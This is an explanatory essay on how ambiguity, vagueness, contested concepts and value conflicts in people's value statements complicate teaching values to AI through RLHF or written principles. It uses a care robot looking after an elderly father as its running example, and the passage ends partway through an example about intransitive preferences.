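# Ambiguity and conflict in human value statements, and what they mean for teaching values to AI

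## What it means for an AI to learn values from what people say

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from their words, choices or ratings, so that no programmer has to write the values in by hand. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in line with human wishes or values. Researchers call whatever an AI should pursue or obey its alignment target. Human values are the best-known candidate, and others are the law and the instructions of an authorised person.

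The main reason for having a machine learn values is that people can say what they want far more easily than they can program it. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2026), a review of research in the field, repeats the example of self-driving cars. We want them to drive safely and smoothly, but that wish is hard to translate into machine language. However, the review also reports that people are poor at stating their preferences explicitly and struggle to express values without referring to concrete examples.

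Suppose a woman leaves her elderly father with a care robot and tells it, "Look after my father. Keep him safe, and let him live the way he wants." This is a value statement, in which a person or group says what matters or how one ought to act. Any neighbour would understand her, but it is much less clear what a machine would learn from her words.

### From the sentence to the behaviour

Suppose the company that makes the robot is still training it and collects thousands of requests like hers. One icy morning, the father wants to walk to the shop alone. "Keep him safe" could mean preventing every avoidable fall, in which case the robot should talk him out of it. It could also mean protecting him from grave harm while he runs his own life, in which case the robot should hand him his stick and let him go. Each of these is a reading, an interpretation of the statement precise enough to settle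 a given case. Before a request can be used in training, someone or something has to choose a reading. This may be the person who rates the robot's behaviour, the engineer who wrote the rater's instructions, or a language model that replaces the human rater.

McKinlay and colleagues call this step contextualisation and treat it as the key process by which an abstract value comes to affect a decision. The step has to be repeated because the right interpretation can change from one decision to the next. For example, they point out that the values relevant to a social care robot's dealings with a patient may differ a good deal from those relevant to its dealings with a nurse or a relative.

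After that the reading has to become a training signal, and developers have two main ways of producing one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people comparing an AI's answers and marking the better one. A second model learns a reward function from these comparisons, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training then makes the AI more likely to give answers with high numbers and less likely to give answers with low ones.

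Training on written principles replaces most of those human judgements with a document. Developers write down how the AI should behave, sometimes in a full model specification or "constitution", and a language model grades the AI's answers against the text. The grades then guide the training as human ratings would.

On both routes, somebody's interpretation ends up in the AI, and it can be hard to tell whose. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a grading list for a text about the artefacts in an exhibit. Some items are labelled "principle" and others "hard rule". One hard rule is that the answer should convey "a sense of intrigue and mystery". The label makes the item binding, but the grader still has to decide what counts as mystery.

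Human ratings record a rater's choice but not the interpretation behind it. Suppose a rater compares two plans for the icy morning. In plan A, the robot keeps the father indoors and orders the groceries. In plan B, it lets him go and follows a few steps behind. She picks B, and the data record only that B beat A. She may have thought that old people who stop walking lose their strength. She may have found A insulting, or disliked both plans and wanted a third. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in such data is often not correct, only better than the alternatives on the screen. He also notes that some early projects let raters mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred an answer, then reduced the mark to a binary choice before training the reward model.

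The usual formula for turning comparisons into scores, the Bradley-Terry model, has no place for reasons either. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two plans, the chance that a rater picks B is

P(B over A) = e^r(B) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

The predicted choice between A and B depends only on the gap between their rewards. If the gap is zero, raters are equally likely to pick either one, and if B's reward is higher by 1, they pick B about 73 percent of the time. So if 27 raters in 100 pick A, the fitted gap is about 1, whether those 27 clicked carelessly or took "safe" in a stricter sense than the others did.

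### Values, preferences, statements and choices

Values, value statements, preferences and choices are easy to confuse in discussions of ratings and rewards, but the father's case shows how they differ. A value is general, such as the importance he places on his independence. A value statement is what someone says about what matters. Here the statement is his daughter's, and she may word it badly or leave half of it out. A preference ranks options, such as walking to the shop over having the groceries delivered. A choice is what he does on a particular morning, when he might stay in because his knee hurts or because he does not want his daughter to worry.

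McKinlay and colleagues distinguish values from preferences in much the same way, with goals in between. In their account, people form goals from their values in a given situation, and their preferences among outcomes depend on both their values and their goals. Lambert distinguishes a choice, which answers "what do I want?", from a preference, which answers "is X better than Y?". He also warns that in reinforcement learning a "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward, unrelated to moral principles, and that papers on RLHF use both senses of the word without always distinguishing them.

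The distinctions matter because different causes can produce the same choice. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who puts career before relationships, who may do so out of ambition or because of pressure from other people. They argue that asking more questions is of limited help, because there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask about. The questioner already needs some idea of what integrity is, for example, to pick out the few comparisons that would reveal whether a person holds it as a value.

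### What 94 papers mean by "value"

Early writers on AI safety did not agree on what values are. *Literature Review*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, covered 22 authors up to early 2019 and found theories that contradict one another, some placing values inside the mind and some only in behaviour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, an August 2026 review by Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, examined the assumptions behind the later technical literature.

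The researchers began with four heavily cited papers on training AI systems from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They ranked these by citation count, removed those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two annotators from a team of five then read each paper and answered 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines "value" and whether it treats values as fixed or changing. The annotators discussed many, but not all, of their disagreements.

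The table gives the main results, with two measures of how much the annotators agreed. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 0 means they agreed no more than expected by chance and 1 means they agreed perfectly.

| What the paper does | Share of the 94 papers | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes "value" | 79% | 75.1% | 0.221 |
| Lets preferences stand in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.467 |
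| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.541 |
| Uses utility maximisation, the pursuit of the highest score on one numerical measure | 87% | 84.2% | 0.365 |

Only 9 percent of the papers based values on principles, and 91 percent did not refer to any specific group of people whose values the AI should follow.

The 79 percent figure is the most quotable of the four but also the least reliable. Its kappa of 0.221 is low. A variant of the measure that allows for lopsided answers raises it to 0.50, but the annotators still did not always agree on what counts as describing a value. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85 percent, while the fifteen figures in their table average about 70 percent. The annotation behind the finding about preferences is more reliable.

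Its weakness is the sample. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles, and the papers that cite them will naturally lean towards learning from preferences. The 82 percent therefore describes the line of research that grew out of RLHF, up to 2024, rather than all thinking about machines and values. McKinlay and colleagues searched a general database for publications up to November 2023, followed up some bibliographies, and coded 172 papers. They too found authors using "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, though only one person did the coding, a weakness of their review. However, most of the papers they reviewed took their idea of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who holds that certain basic values are common to all cultures. This seems to conflict with the first sample, in which 79 percent offered no description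 at all. McKinlay and colleagues probably found more theory because they screened for papers that attempt to define value alignment.

Leaving "values" undefined does not always reflect confusion. The problem arises when researchers measure preferences and then present the result as a finding about values. Smart and colleagues quote Ouyang and colleagues, whose 2022 paper on training GPT-3 to follow instructions was one of the four starting points, as saying that their method fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not to "human values" in any broader sense. They also quote Burns and colleagues (2023), who assume that a very capable research model can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling the philosophy of values. That assumption is open to dispute, but it is deliberate.

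### What a preference leaves out

The fullest argument that this substitution matters comes from *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). They observe that a preference is, mathematically, just an ordering of two options. It can be interpreted as a disposition to choose, a liking, or a considered judgement that one option is better overall, but each interpretation contains only the bare notion of "better", which philosophers call a thin concept. Helpfulness, honesty and health are thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. To judge whether the robot is helping the father, one has to work out what he is trying to do and whether the robot's action got him closer to it. A ranking of B above A is at most the result of that work. On this view, people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a method that starts from preferences skips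 the reasons and values behind them.

When the same rankings fit two different reasons, those reasons can lead to opposite behaviour in a situation that nobody rated. For example, the raters might consistently approve of letting the father walk on icy mornings, and he might later want to stop taking his heart tablets. If they approved of the walks because exercise keeps him healthy, their reason counts against letting him stop. If they approved because his life is his own to run, it counts in favour of letting him stop, or at least against forcing him to continue.

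Defenders of reward functions can answer that an engineer could put the values back in by making helpfulness, safety and independence separate inputs for the function to weigh. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this answer but think it is not enough. Helpfulness cannot be observed directly, as the temperature of a room can, because applying the concept takes the kind of reasoning about another person's aims described above. They also dispute the assumption behind a single weighted total, that distinct values can always be traded against each other on one scale.

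There is a better answer, I think one has to concede, in how the systems actually work.

Lambert explains that the reward model in RLHF is usually itself a language model, which developers train further on the comparisons. By then it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing about help, safety and independence, so it may well learn the concept that the raters had in mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that language models might approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. Their objection is therefore stronger against the theory that values are preferences than against every system that learned from preference data. But we cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the model learned the raters' reason or a similar one that fits the same rankings.

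Written principles avoid this loss, because the words "safe" and "the way he wants" stay in the text. But they bring back the original difficulty with the daughter's sentence. Edelman and colleagues imagine an AI with the principle "be helpful to users" and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns something, or explain the ideas without giving the answers, and each of these is arguably the helpful response.

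The first question is whether people's value statements really are ambiguous and conflict with each other, or only seem to until one knows enough about the speaker and the situation. If the ambiguity and conflict are real, the second question is what they imply for the choice of alignment target. One conclusion is that human values are a poor target and that developers should give an AI an easier one, such as doing what an authorised person asks, as that person means it. The opposite conclusion is that every target is equally hard, whether the difficulty lies in specifying it (saying what the target is) or instilling it (getting the AI to pursue it). For example, a robot that only follows instructions still has to work out what the daughter meant by "safe".

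## How one value statement can have several readings

A value statement can leave a hearer unsure what to do because it is ambiguous, vague or underspecified, or because it relies on a contested concept. What would help depends on which of these is the reason.

A statement is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. The test is whether someone can answer both yes and no about the same facts without contradicting themselves. In the stock example, the answer to "Did he walk to the bank?" can be yes if "bank" means the riverbank and no if it means the lender. Ambiguity is usually easy to fix. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called an argument between someone thinking of savings banks and someone thinking of riverbanks "pointless in the most trivial and irritating way".

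A vague statement, unlike an ambiguous one, has only one meaning, but that meaning has no sharp boundary. A word is vague if people who know all the facts about a series of cases, each slightly different from the last, agree about both ends of the series but cannot say where the word starts to apply. "Bald" is vague because people cannot say where baldness begins in a line of men who each have one hair fewer than the man before.

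A statement is underspecified if it omits a detail needed to decide the case. "Feed the cat", for example, does not give a time. Adding one doesn't require explaining any word or making it more precise, since "feed the cat at six" and "feed the cat at eight" both fit the original request and use "feed" in the same sense.

The last kind is a contested concept, one whose proper use people dispute on moral grounds. Suppose a brother and sister are dividing an inheritance. He says equal shares are fair, and she says she should have more because she nursed their parents. If they were only using one word for two ideas, replacing it with "fair-equal" for his and "fair-deserved" for hers would end the quarrel. If each still insists that the other's division is not really fair, the concept is contested.

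The daughter's "keep him safe" contains all four.

| Kind | What is unclear | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Safe" can mean "out of danger" or "no danger to others", which matters if the father leaves the gas on in a block of flats | Asking the daughter which she meant |
| Underspecification | Whether the robot should open his post to look for letters from fraudsters | Asking her, provided she has a view |
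| Vagueness | Pavements range from dry to sheet ice, and no single point marks where a walk stops being safe | Somebody drawing a line, since no further fact will reveal one |
| Contested concept | Whether a man whom the robot keeps indoors against his will is safe in the sense that good care requires | Moral argument, or a decision by someone entitled to make it |

On the icy morning, "safe" could mean no avoidable fall at all or only no grave harm. Even with a separate word for each reading, the daughter and a neighbour would still argue about how to treat him, so their dispute is mostly about a contested concept rather than ambiguity. It also involves some vagueness about how much risk is too much. A weather forecast or a bone scan would help only with estimating the chance that he will fall. That uncertainty is about facts, and it can remain when everybody agrees on what the words mean.

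### Cases that nobody foresaw

Lawyers have studied unclear rules for much longer than computer scientists have. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart concluded that a rule has a core of cases where it plainly applies, surrounded by a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, as Schauer recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008).

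Hart did not think that this made rules useless. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argues that law works over vast areas of life because people share an ability to recognise particular acts and things as instances of a general description, but that this ability fails in some cases. He called this the open texture of rules, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who explained it as the possibility of vagueness. A word may seem precise until a case arises that nobody had considered. For example, the father might grow so attached to the robot that he stops phoning his friends. Before there were care robots, nobody had to decide whether a man in that position was safe.

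Hart gave two reasons why rule-makers cannot prevent this by thinking harder beforehand. The first is "relative ignorance of fact", which means that they cannot foresee every case. The second is "relative indeterminacy of aim", which means that they have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park and were thinking of ordinary cars. They never considered whether quiet mattered more than a child's pleasure in a toy car, so a judge has no hidden intention to uncover and must make what Hart called a fresh choice.

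The same may be true of the daughter. If she has never considered how much risk she would accept for the sake of her father's walks, a robot that asks her will get a decision she makes on the spot rather than a report of what she meant.

### Disagreement about the core of a concept

People can disagree about how a term applies even in its clearest cases, not only in the penumbra at the edge of a rule. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with a dispute over whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera. Both sides agree on what "painted in oils" means, so a chemist could settle the matter. If they dispute whether the picture is a work of art, they may not agree on how to use the term, and a chemist could not settle that.

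Gallie held that people endlessly dispute the proper use of concepts such as art, democracy and social justice, and that each side can offer good reasons. He set seven conditions for such a concept. Among them, applying the concept to something must be a form of praise, and the concept must have several parts that people can rank differently. Rival users must also recognise that others contest their use, and they must all look back to a shared original example. Contested concepts differ from vague ones in where the disagreement lies. An encyclopedia entry, *Essentially contested concept*, explains that "essential" means the disagreement is at the core of the concept and not only at its borderlines.

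"Safe" meets only some of Gallie's conditions. It usually expresses approval, and it has parts that people rank differently, such as avoiding a broken hip, keeping one's savings and not being afraid. But there is no original example of safety that all sides look back to. "Safe" is therefore contested in the plain sense defined above, but probably not in Gallie's sense. His thesis is also open to doubt, because a long dispute might just be one that nobody has resolved yet.

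Dworkin's distinction between a concept and its conceptions helps explain how people can disagree this deeply and still be talking about the same thing. The concept is the abstract idea that all sides share, and the conceptions are rival accounts of what it requires. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he imagines telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of. He is also ready to admit that an act he thought was fair was unfair, if one of them can convince him, because he asked them to be fair rather than to follow his current opinions about fairness.

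The distinction affects what a robot should learn when it is taught values. If the daughter meant her own conception of safety, the robot should find out her opinions, but if she meant the concept, it should find out what safety requires, which she could be wrong about. Most people probably mean some of both.

A critic can reply that the shared concept may have too little content to guide anyone. If the daughter and the neighbour agree only that the father should not come to harm, and disagree about what counts as harm, then telling the robot to serve the concept gives it very little guidance.

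### Why more examples do not close the gap

Showing an AI what developers want, instead of describing it, can also be ambiguous. Hart considered a father who takes off his hat on entering a church and tells his son to do as he does. The boy still does not know whether he must use the same hand or take the hat off just as slowly. Caputo reports that for Hart the example was not enough without a rule specifying which features mattered.

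Ludwig Wittgenstein described a more general form of this difficulty in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In his example, a teacher shows a pupil how to add 2 and checks the answers up to 1000. When asked to continue, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008. He believes he is continuing in the same way, and his answers are consistent with everything he was shown.

Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about meaning in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He invented an operation called "quus":

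x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so the correct answer is 5. Your past sums cannot refute him, because they fit both operations. Appealing to a further rule, such as counting two heaps together, does not help, because he can raise the same doubt about "counting". Similarly, if a thousand ratings of winter walks include no morning as cold as minus 10 degrees, they fit both a rule that treats all mornings alike and one that changes at that temperature.

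The usual reply is that shared practice fixes the rule well enough. After a few dozen examples, nearly everyone taught to add will answer 125. Kripke's solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, was that we say someone means addition when their answers agree with the community's. Other readers think Wittgenstein never accepted the puzzle, and point to his remark that there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation and which shows in how we act. On either reading, the mere possibility of quus is no reason to doubt everyday arithmetic.

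This answers the sceptic, but it depends on people continuing to apply a word in the same way. They almost always do so with "plus". They also agree that a burning kitchen isn't "safe", but they disagree about an icy pavement. The puzzle applies to both words, so it doesn't show a special defect in value words, although people start to disagree about those sooner.

### From judges to language models

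A language model has learned from a vast record of how people use words, so it might be said to have absorbed the practice of using them. Caputo compares the model to a judge, because it extends its training data to new cases as a judge extends precedents. Both need further guidance when the past material supports several answers.

He matches two legal theories to two ways of giving that guidance. Dworkin thought judges should read the law in light of principles such as justice and fairness. Training on a written constitution resembles this, because the model applies a word like "fair" using the meaning it picked up from its training data. But developers find it hard to predict how the model will apply the word. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein preferred to reason from one decided case to the next. People who disagree about principles can often agree on the result in a particular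 case, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement.

Researchers at the University of Washington have applied the second idea to AI. They took questions from an online legal-advice forum and asked legal experts how an AI should respond and which details would change their minds, such as many of a company's customers being children. A language model then varied those details to produce new cases, and members of the public judged the AI's answers to them. But the trouble with the hat also applies to examples. Sunstein concedes that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, so a judge needs some view of which resemblances matter.

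Caputo, who later began working with the Washington team, suggests combining principles and cases. People would choose a principle and then decide sample cases under it, so that the cases clarify what the principle means. This is sensible but was untested when he wrote. Nobody had yet used the case collection to train a language model, and he says that only experiments can show which combination works.

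The comparison with judges is weakest on accountability. A judge publishes reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, finds nothing equivalent in most training data. He draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that a principle does not determine how to apply it when it is too broad, when it conflicts with another principle or when the facts are unclear. Someone then has to use their own judgement, which may enter through the instructions to raters, a rule for breaking ties or the method of pooling ratings. The final label does not show these judgements, so a dataset can appear to follow the stated principles even when the judgements determined much of the labelling. His evidence comes from Buyl and colleagues, who found that human and AI raters often had such discretion and did not always use it in the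 same way.

Razeghi adds that an AI's behavior shows how it interprets a principle. Given an unclear request, it may ask a question, answer tentatively, refuse or offer something more limited. A test that has the AI choose between two prepared answers will miss some of these responses. For example, a robot might choose following the father at a distance over locking him in, but if it had been free to respond in its own way, it might first have asked him how steady he felt. The argument is persuasive, although it groups together problems that need different solutions. For instance, a weather report can resolve doubt about the ice but not about what "safe" should mean.

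### Whether people mean the same thing by the same word

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) uses an existing survey called PRISM to examine how far people agree in practice when they use the same words to tell an AI how to behave. In the survey, 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries imagined that they were instructing an AI and described how it should behave, in two to five sentences in their own words. One researcher sorted every answer by the values it mentioned. A second person did the same for a tenth of the answers, and a language model sorted the full set as a check.

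Truthfulness came first by a wide margin. It appeared in 49 percent of the answers, and no other value reached a quarter. Most of the people who asked for it wrote only a word or two, such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who said more wanted different things:

- to see all sides, so that they could form their own opinion
- reliable sources or the consensus of experts
- claims that had passed peer review or fact-checking
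- knowledge that is unpopular or that others might call politically incorrect

These requests often call for the same answer, but they call for different ones when, say, a user asks about a medical claim that most experts reject and a vocal minority defends. An AI that gives each side equal space will then disappoint a user who wanted the expert consensus. In one conversation the researchers checked, a participant asked whether Covid vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda.

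The evidence is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call the ideas of truth "potentially incompatible" but do not show that they conflict, and they do not count how many people held each one. The answers averaged 40 words and reflect whatever came to mind first, so someone who asked for sources may also have wanted to hear all sides. The two human coders agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. Although the sample spans 75 countries, it covers Africa, South America and Asia thinly.

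Some of these people probably mean the same thing by "true". Someone who trusts journals and someone who wants every side may both think a true claim is one that fits the facts, but disagree about how a chatbot should find such claims. If so, they could change each other's minds with evidence, such as data on how often peer review fails. But a developer who writes "be truthful" still has to choose between their methods.

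The study cites a clearer example from earlier research by Hohendanner and colleagues, who asked people in Nigeria, Germany and Japan about AI in education. All three groups wanted the AI to be accessible. The Nigerian participants meant that its output should be good, while the German and Japanese participants meant that it should adapt to the individual.

In the same survey, about 21 percent of respondents asked for something the researchers classed as keeping people free from danger. Some wanted warnings before violent or sexual material, some wanted the AI to refuse to help terrorists, and a few were thinking of Asimov's laws of robotics. The researchers chose that label, so these answers do not prove that people understood the word "safe" differently. But they suggest how much a developer leaves open by writing only "keep people safe".

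Judgements of harm provide a second kind of evidence. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the harmless end of the scale, and a question about how to traffic children marked the harmful end. A language model had written 62,612 requests at graded levels of harm, and an algorithm designed to favour the middle of the range selected most of the 150 from there.

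The raters disagreed most about requests written to be moderately or fairly harmful. One of these asked which objects the academic literature most often records in cases of self-harm. This request is underspecified in the sense above, because a rater who pictures a student will score it lower than one who pictures somebody in danger, even if both define harm the same way. Other raters may have put the boundary of harm in a different place, or may have thought it wrong in principle to withhold published facts. A score of 60 could result from any of these, so the study measures differences in judgement, not in meaning.

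Some of the disagreement reflected fairly stable differences between people rather than carelessness. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one person's scores for 100 requests, its predictions of that person's other 50 scores were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average scores instead. Some of these differences may be mere habits, such as never using the top of the scale. Traits such as education, politics and personal values explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in scores, or 6.9 percent once the researchers allowed the traits to interact, while features of the requests explained 27.3 percent.

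People also differ when they try to name the value behind a statement. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, give the example of an argument that a multi-party system would bring fresh ideas into politics. One annotator may see a concern for equal opportunity, and another a concern for achievement and personal security. The researchers used labels from four Western annotators to train a language model to flag arguments the annotators would disagree about. The model's F1 score, which rewards both catching real disagreements and avoiding false alarms, was 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. Four annotators are very few, but the result suggests that a statement's wording can help predict whether people will read it differently, which could help a robot decide when to ask for clarification.

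### How much context removes

People who talk to each other every day seldom misunderstand requests like the daughter's. This suggests an objection to everything above, which is that context removes nearly all of the ambiguity in value statements, and they look unclear only because philosophers take them out of context.

Suppose the robot has been told to keep the father safe, and his sleeve catches fire while he is cooking. Context doesn't have to settle whether "safe" means out of danger or not dangerous to others, or where its boundary lies, because every reasonable reading leads to the same action. Most of what a care robot does may well be like this, as Hart thought most applications of the law were. Neither of the two larger studies can show how often reasonable readings lead to different actions, because the survey asked for general principles without a situation to apply them to,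 and *PluriHarms* deliberately chose borderline requests.

Suppose the robot in the icy morning example has all the information it could get. It knows the state of the pavement and of the father's bones, and it estimates the chance of a serious fall at 1 in 300. It knows that he understands the risk, that the walk is the best part of his day, and that his daughter worries but has never forbidden it. It has also asked her which sense of "safe" she meant, and she said his safety, not other people's. Her answer resolves the ambiguity, and the context fills in most of what she left unsaid. But these facts don't establish whether a 1 in 300 risk is safe, or whether forbidding him to leave the house would keep him safe in the way that good care requires.

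Context can even make a seemingly clear case uncertain. Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who debated Hart in 1958, objected that Hart reduced interpretation to finding the meaning of single words such as "vehicle". He asked about a truck in perfect working order that some citizens want to set up in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle in ordinary talk, but as Schauer explains, Fuller thought that we could not know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Similarly, "Keep him safe" seems to require the robot to hold on to the father's arm when he stumbles, until it learns that he is practising getting up from a fall, as his physiotherapist told him to.

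The robot could ask the daughter about the walk too. If she said no, it would have an instruction to follow, but she would be deciding the matter, not explaining what she had meant. The father could fairly ask why the decision was hers.

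## When values conflict and when they contradict each other

Even after the daughter has explained what she means by "safe", her two wishes can pull against each other. On the icy morning, the robot cannot both keep her father as safe as possible and let him live the way he wants. Writers on AI often conclude from such cases that human values are contradictory, but they use the word for at least five things:

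- Two statements may be logically inconsistent, so that no possible situation satisfies both. "See that he goes out alone every day" and "never let him go out alone" are an example.
- Two values may conflict in a particular case, as they do on the icy morning, although the robot could serve both on a dry one.
- A person's preferences may run in a circle. The daughter may prefer one home for her father to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.
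- A person may change his mind. The father may want to live alone in January and want company in June.
- People may disagree, as when the daughter wants her father to stay in and he wants to go out.

Strictly speaking, only logical inconsistency is a contradiction. Changes of mind and disagreements stop looking like contradictions once the robot records who wanted what, and when. If someone wanted to live alone in January and wanted company in June, the two wishes are compatible. The robot still has to decide which wish to act on, and whose. Conflicts and circular preferences take longer to explain.

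### Rules that some world would let us obey

Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if they could all be true together. In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a similar test for rules. A set of rules is consistent, on her account, if people in some possible world could obey all of them, whatever circumstances arose there. Philosophers as different as Kant and Mill had tried to show that their theories leave no room for real moral dilemmas, apparently because they feared that a theory with dilemmas must be inconsistent. Marcus held that dilemmas are real but need not make a theory inconsistent.

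The daughter's two instructions pass this test. The robot could obey both every day in a world without ice, or in one where old men's bones never break. Since the conflict comes from the ice and the father's bones, the robot may be able to remove it by gritting the path or finding him spiked shoes. But "see that he goes out alone every day" and "never let him go out alone" contradict each other, so the robot couldn't obey both whatever it changed about the path or his shoes.

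However, the test is very lenient. "Never let him go out alone" and "let him go out alone whenever he asks" also pass, because there is a possible world in which he never asks. If he asks every morning, the robot will have to break one of the two rules every morning. A developer who has shown that a list of principles is consistent in this sense therefore knows almost nothing about how often they will conflict in use.

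Most moral rules can also be understood so that they don't contradict each other even when they conflict. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, gives the example of a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, and who could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. He should break it, but for Ross this doesn't refute the rule that people should keep promises, because keeping a promise is a prima facie duty, one that holds unless something weightier opposes it. He suggested seven duties of this kind: keeping faith, making amends, gratitude, justice, doing good to others, improving oneself and not injuring others. He compared them to forces in physics. Gravity pulls a body in one direction, but how the body moves depends on all the forces acting on it.

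If the daughter's instructions work like this, they mean "his safety matters" and "his freedom matters", and both are still true on the icy morning. They would contradict each other only if each also meant "and this must always come first".

An outweighed duty does not disappear either. Ross thought that someone who rightly breaks a promise should still feel compunction and should make it up to the other person. By the same reasoning, a robot that persuades the father to stay in owes him something, perhaps a walk in the afternoon when the ice has melted. A ranking of the two plans does not record that remaining obligation.

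A drawback of Ross's account is that it offers no principle for deciding which duty takes priority. He thought that we study the situation and form an opinion, much as we judge how beautiful a poem is overall after noticing that some of its qualities are beautiful and others are not. He did say that not injuring people generally binds us more strictly than helping them, and that a slight gain is not enough to justify breaking a promise. For example, he doubted that we should break a promise to one person if keeping it would do 1,000 units of good and breaking it would do 1,001 units for someone else.

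Ross replied to critics who wanted a principle for settling conflicts between duties that his rivals had none either. Someone who believes that we should always produce the most good still has to say whether a piece of knowledge is worth more than a pleasure, and can offer only an opinion. That is a fair reply to a rival philosopher, but it helps an engineer less, because Ross leaves to judgement the step that the robot has to perform.

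### Firm opinions and half-formed ones

Writers on AI safety often use "contradictory" to mean something weaker than logical inconsistency. Armstrong (2018), in *Defining the ways human values are messy*, uses it for firm and strong opinions that conflict. His examples include conflicts between respecting human rights and reducing harm, between enjoying food and wanting to be thin, and between loyalty to one's family and more universal values. All of these pass Marcus's test, so strictly speaking they are conflicts rather than contradictions.

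Armstrong calls values "underdefined" when people have no strong opinion and their answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. New technology often produces such cases, because people have to extend their old values to it by analogy. He also calls values "changeable", because they shift with things like social pressure, new information and a person's role in life, and "manipulable", because a capable person or AI can push them in a chosen direction.

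He also observes that no clear line divides contradictory values from underdefined ones. Suppose the daughter feels a little uneasy about her father's walks and also thinks, without much conviction, that he should decide for himself. Her values are underdefined. Then he falls, they quarrel, and she comes to hold both opinions firmly. Her values are now contradictory in Armstrong's sense, though they did not become so on any particular day. A robot that questioned her early on could get almost any answer by choosing its words. Later it would get firm answers about both safety and freedom, but they would not settle what it should do about the walk.

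A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that "contradictory" values could just as well be called "decomposable". Someone's preference about food may be a balance between a part that likes eating and a part that wants to be thin, which the commenter considered the opposite of a mess. The commenter also found most changes in values unsurprising. A man who cared more about food than his weight, then changed his mind after his health suffered, has learned from experience as any rational person would.

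The objection is correct for people who have settled how much of one thing they would give up for another. A man who, year after year, eats cake at weddings but never on weekdays has one stable preference with two parts. But the commenter assumes that the trade-off has been settled. If the man's choices follow no pattern, or he cannot say which option he prefers, separating his preference into parts describes his difficulty without resolving it.

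### What a single score requires

The idea of "one consistent preference" has an exact meaning. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, so that a person prefers X to Y exactly when

u(X) > u(Y).

A utility function u can represent the person's preferences only if they are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two outcomes, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she also prefers X to Z. Both conditions are necessary because u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, and if u(X) > u(Y) and u(Y) > u(Z), then u(X) > u(Z).

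When the list of outcomes is finite, the two conditions are also enough, because anyone can rank the outcomes and number them from the bottom up. These numbers give only the order. To weigh risks, such as a 1 in 300 chance of a serious fall, the numbers must also show how much better one outcome is than another, which requires further conditions on how the person chooses between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern set out those conditions in 1944. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that standard reward functions assume complete preferences. They suggest alternatives that can leave some pairs unranked, such as giving an outcome a range of values or a separate number for each thing that matters.

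Sensible opinions can easily fail to be transitive. Suppose the father can no longer manage as he has been doing, and the family is considering three arrangements:

- A: he lives at home alone, with only the robot.
- B: he lives at home with a live-in carer.
- C: he moves to a flat in a care home.

The flat is safest because nurses are on duty, and living alone is the most dangerous, so the order for safety is C, B, A. Living alone gives him the most independence. In the flat he would at least have his own front door, while a live-in carer would be in his kitchen all day, so the order for independence is A, C, B. The carer could take him to see his neighbours, whereas the flat is across town, so the order for closeness to neighbours is B, A, C.

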